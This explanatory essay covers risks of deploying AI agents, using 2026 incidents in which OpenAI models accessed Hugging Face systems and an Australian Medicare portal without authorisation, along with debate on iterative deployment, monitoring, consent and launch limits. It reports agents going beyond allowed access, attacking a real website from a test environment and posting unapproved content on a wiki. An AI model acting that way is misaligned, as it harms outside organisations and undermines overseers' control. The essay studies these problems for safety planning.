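An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic,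 because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor.

The delay was much longer in Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One model was researching public spending on medicines and gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The timeline below uses the American date for the breach.

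| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the portal going offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

Each stage needs a different remedy. OpenAI sent its email to a public tip-off inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Faster handling there would have saved at most five days, while a duty to report at once would have saved up to 29. The longest stage was the one before anyone at either organisation knew about the breach.

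OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its older records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

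OpenAI's first description was also too favourable. Its email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still found no access to individual patients' records. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. The correction supports that lesson, because OpenAI's first account was inaccurate even after four weeks of waiting.

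Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached outside organisations in tests dating back to April, so the public did not know for roughly three months or more. Sometimes outsiders make an incident public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, which the company had not disclosed.

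By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things people hadn't intended. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have models search about 50 petabytes of records for more. A benefits office couldn't afford such a search, and there may be other incidents that nobody has found yet.

### OpenAI's case for learning from deployment

Some developers argue that gradual release is the best way to find dangers before they become severe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden leap. If that were true, experience with weak systems would teach people little about the system that mattered, and developers should treat even weak ones with great caution. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 for this reason.

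It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so people can learn from each one how to make the next one safer. On this view, withholding a system prevents that learning, because real use reveals risks that theory and laboratory tests miss. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI's long-running model, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, is good evidence for this argument because limited internal use exposed its faults before customers had access.

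The company doesn't claim that developers should release every system this way. It says lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and accepts that some future model may be too risky despite its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, give access only to trusted users, or release tools the model has made instead of the model itself. It also says that before developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they should consider how malicious people could modify the model. Developers can't undo publication once others have copied the weights.

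### Wentworth's case against relying on it

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most fields. He argues that if this also works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones in which it fails. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those futures.

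Two familiar reasons iterative development might fail are a sudden jump in capability and a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks there are simpler and more robust ones. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they make the software fail silently. Wentworth believes training a model on people's ratings has the same effect, because it rewards faults the raters overlook.

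Some harms are missed because nobody thinks to ask about them. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator, which works as promised. People around the world build one before anyone realises that it can easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not have revealed the danger. A second AI could warn people, but they might not know enough to check the warning. A benefits office that asks an AI model what to monitor has a milder version of this problem.

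Feedback can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became apparent only after decades of widespread use. Some goals are also hard to measure at all. Wentworth quotes an argument by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that trial and error can show how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether voting for her serves that person's interests.

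Wentworth's argument identifies where the worst risks would be, but not how likely they are. The evidence on his claim about ratings is mixed. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows that ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but users noticed the flattery within days. Wentworth could reply that they noticed it because it was obvious, and that he is worried about faults nobody has reported.

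Another objection is that iteration can work to a degree. Researchers can turn a problem that seems untestable into a small experiment, for example by training a weak model to deceive and checking whether their monitors catch it. Even if people have only one chance to get a very powerful system right, they can first learn from many failures of weaker ones. People disagree about how much of that learning carries over to the powerful system. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with a model that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that always does. It calls its own discussion unsatisfying, and says that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

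thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, questions OpenAI's assumption that AI will remain a "mere tool" under human direction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things no human had directed, which supports his criticism, although they were running with reduced safeguards.

Both sides can find support in that attack. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and responded by pausing some training and requiring monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of its stronger models. A serious incident therefore did lead to changes before a worse one. But an earlier, smaller failure in late May hadn't led to changes that prevented the attack. This is a more practical objection to iterative deployment than the fusion generator, because the process fails if even one team doesn't pass on what it has seen.

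Most of the likely mistakes by the benefits office's agent, such as wrong sums or unclear letters, are small, visible and at least partly repairable, so the office can learn from them while the agent is in use. It shouldn't rely on learning this way for leaked addresses or bulk actions.

### The public as a test population

Someone who joins a drug trial normally gives informed consent and can leave at any time. A claimant in the agent's canary release may not know she is in one, and needs the money too much to leave. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour, but only where users' settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Those settings give users some control over their data, but allowing that use isn't consent to be harmed by a model's mistakes, and the claimant has no such setting.

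A defender of the trial could point out that the office doesn't ask for consent before it trains a new officer or rewrites a form. Refusing to use an agent that makes fewer mistakes than officers also harms people. This is a good argument once shadow mode has provided evidence that the agent is more accurate, but it doesn't justify leaving the few people the agent harms to bear the losses themselves.

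The office could let claimants choose an officer instead of the agent, without a longer wait. The trial would then produce less information about the people who opt out. If most of them have complicated cases, a clean record will mainly cover simple ones, and the office shouldn't use it to justify extending the agent to everyone else.

The first 300 claimants take a risk that benefits later claimants. Choosing them at random is fairer than starting in the poorest district, but a £600 demand that would annoy someone with savings may leave someone else without rent money. The office can reduce this inequality by starting with tasks in which mistakes do little harm.

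Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had agreed to be involved. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and report it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Claimants can't consent on behalf of outside organizations like these, so an agent's developer and deployer have to protect them in other ways.

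Whether people get redress also depends on whether they have to ask for it. In the earlier example, 25 people a month receive wrong demands, but only the five who appeal get their money back. If the office also paid £200 in compensation for each successful appeal, it would pay £1,000 a month. Compensating all 25 people would cost £5,000, so the office would have little financial reason to look for the other 20. A fairer rule would require the office to search its traces after every confirmed fault, and to refund and compensate everyone affected without waiting for them to apply.

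### What to settle before launch

The office can set limits on its own agent without deciding between OpenAI and Wentworth. It can begin with a list of actions the agent may never take, such as ordering a repayment, deleting traces, or sending a file on several claimants outside the office. It should enforce these limits by withholding the tools and permissions those actions require, because monitoring may come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's monitor reviews actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

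The limits have to apply during testing too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website. The test environment had an internet connection by mistake, and the model attacked the real site. The benefits office should therefore check that its test copy can't reach real registers or printers, even if nobody expects the agent to try.

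The office can require a delay before steps that are hard to reverse, but the delay helps only if someone uses it to check. Suppose about 480 letters wait in the print queue for a day and an officer reads 20 of them at random. She has an 88% chance of catching a fault that affects one letter in ten, but only a 2% chance of catching one that affects one in 1,000. A daily sample protects fairly well against widespread errors. To catch a rare but severe error, such as revealing a protected address, an officer has to check every letter to the people at risk.

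Liability is harder to settle after an incident, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. Australia's government had to seek urgent advice on whether the Medicare breach involved any offences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which suggests rules based on intent may not fit such cases well. A claimant also can't find out whether the model, a tool or an instruction caused her loss. The office should therefore compensate her first, then recover the money from its supplier under the contract, depending on who controlled the part that failed. The contract should also require the supplier to phone a named duty officer within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, even if the facts are incomplete. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related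 cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome this.

The office also needs to state how much harm would end the trial. Suppose it will tolerate £10,000 of harm from wrong demands and counts each one as £800. That allows 12 wrong demands. If reviewers find only half of them, the office has to stop when they find the sixth, or sooner if errors take months to surface.

When harm can't be repaired, the limit for stopping the trial may have to be a single case. If one of the agent's letters reveals a protected address, the office should stop the trial, because it may not be able to find the cause before the next letter goes out. It should do this even though officers also make such mistakes and one letter doesn't prove that the agent is worse than they are. The office should publish these limits before the first real case, and the project team should have no power to raise them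 during the trial.
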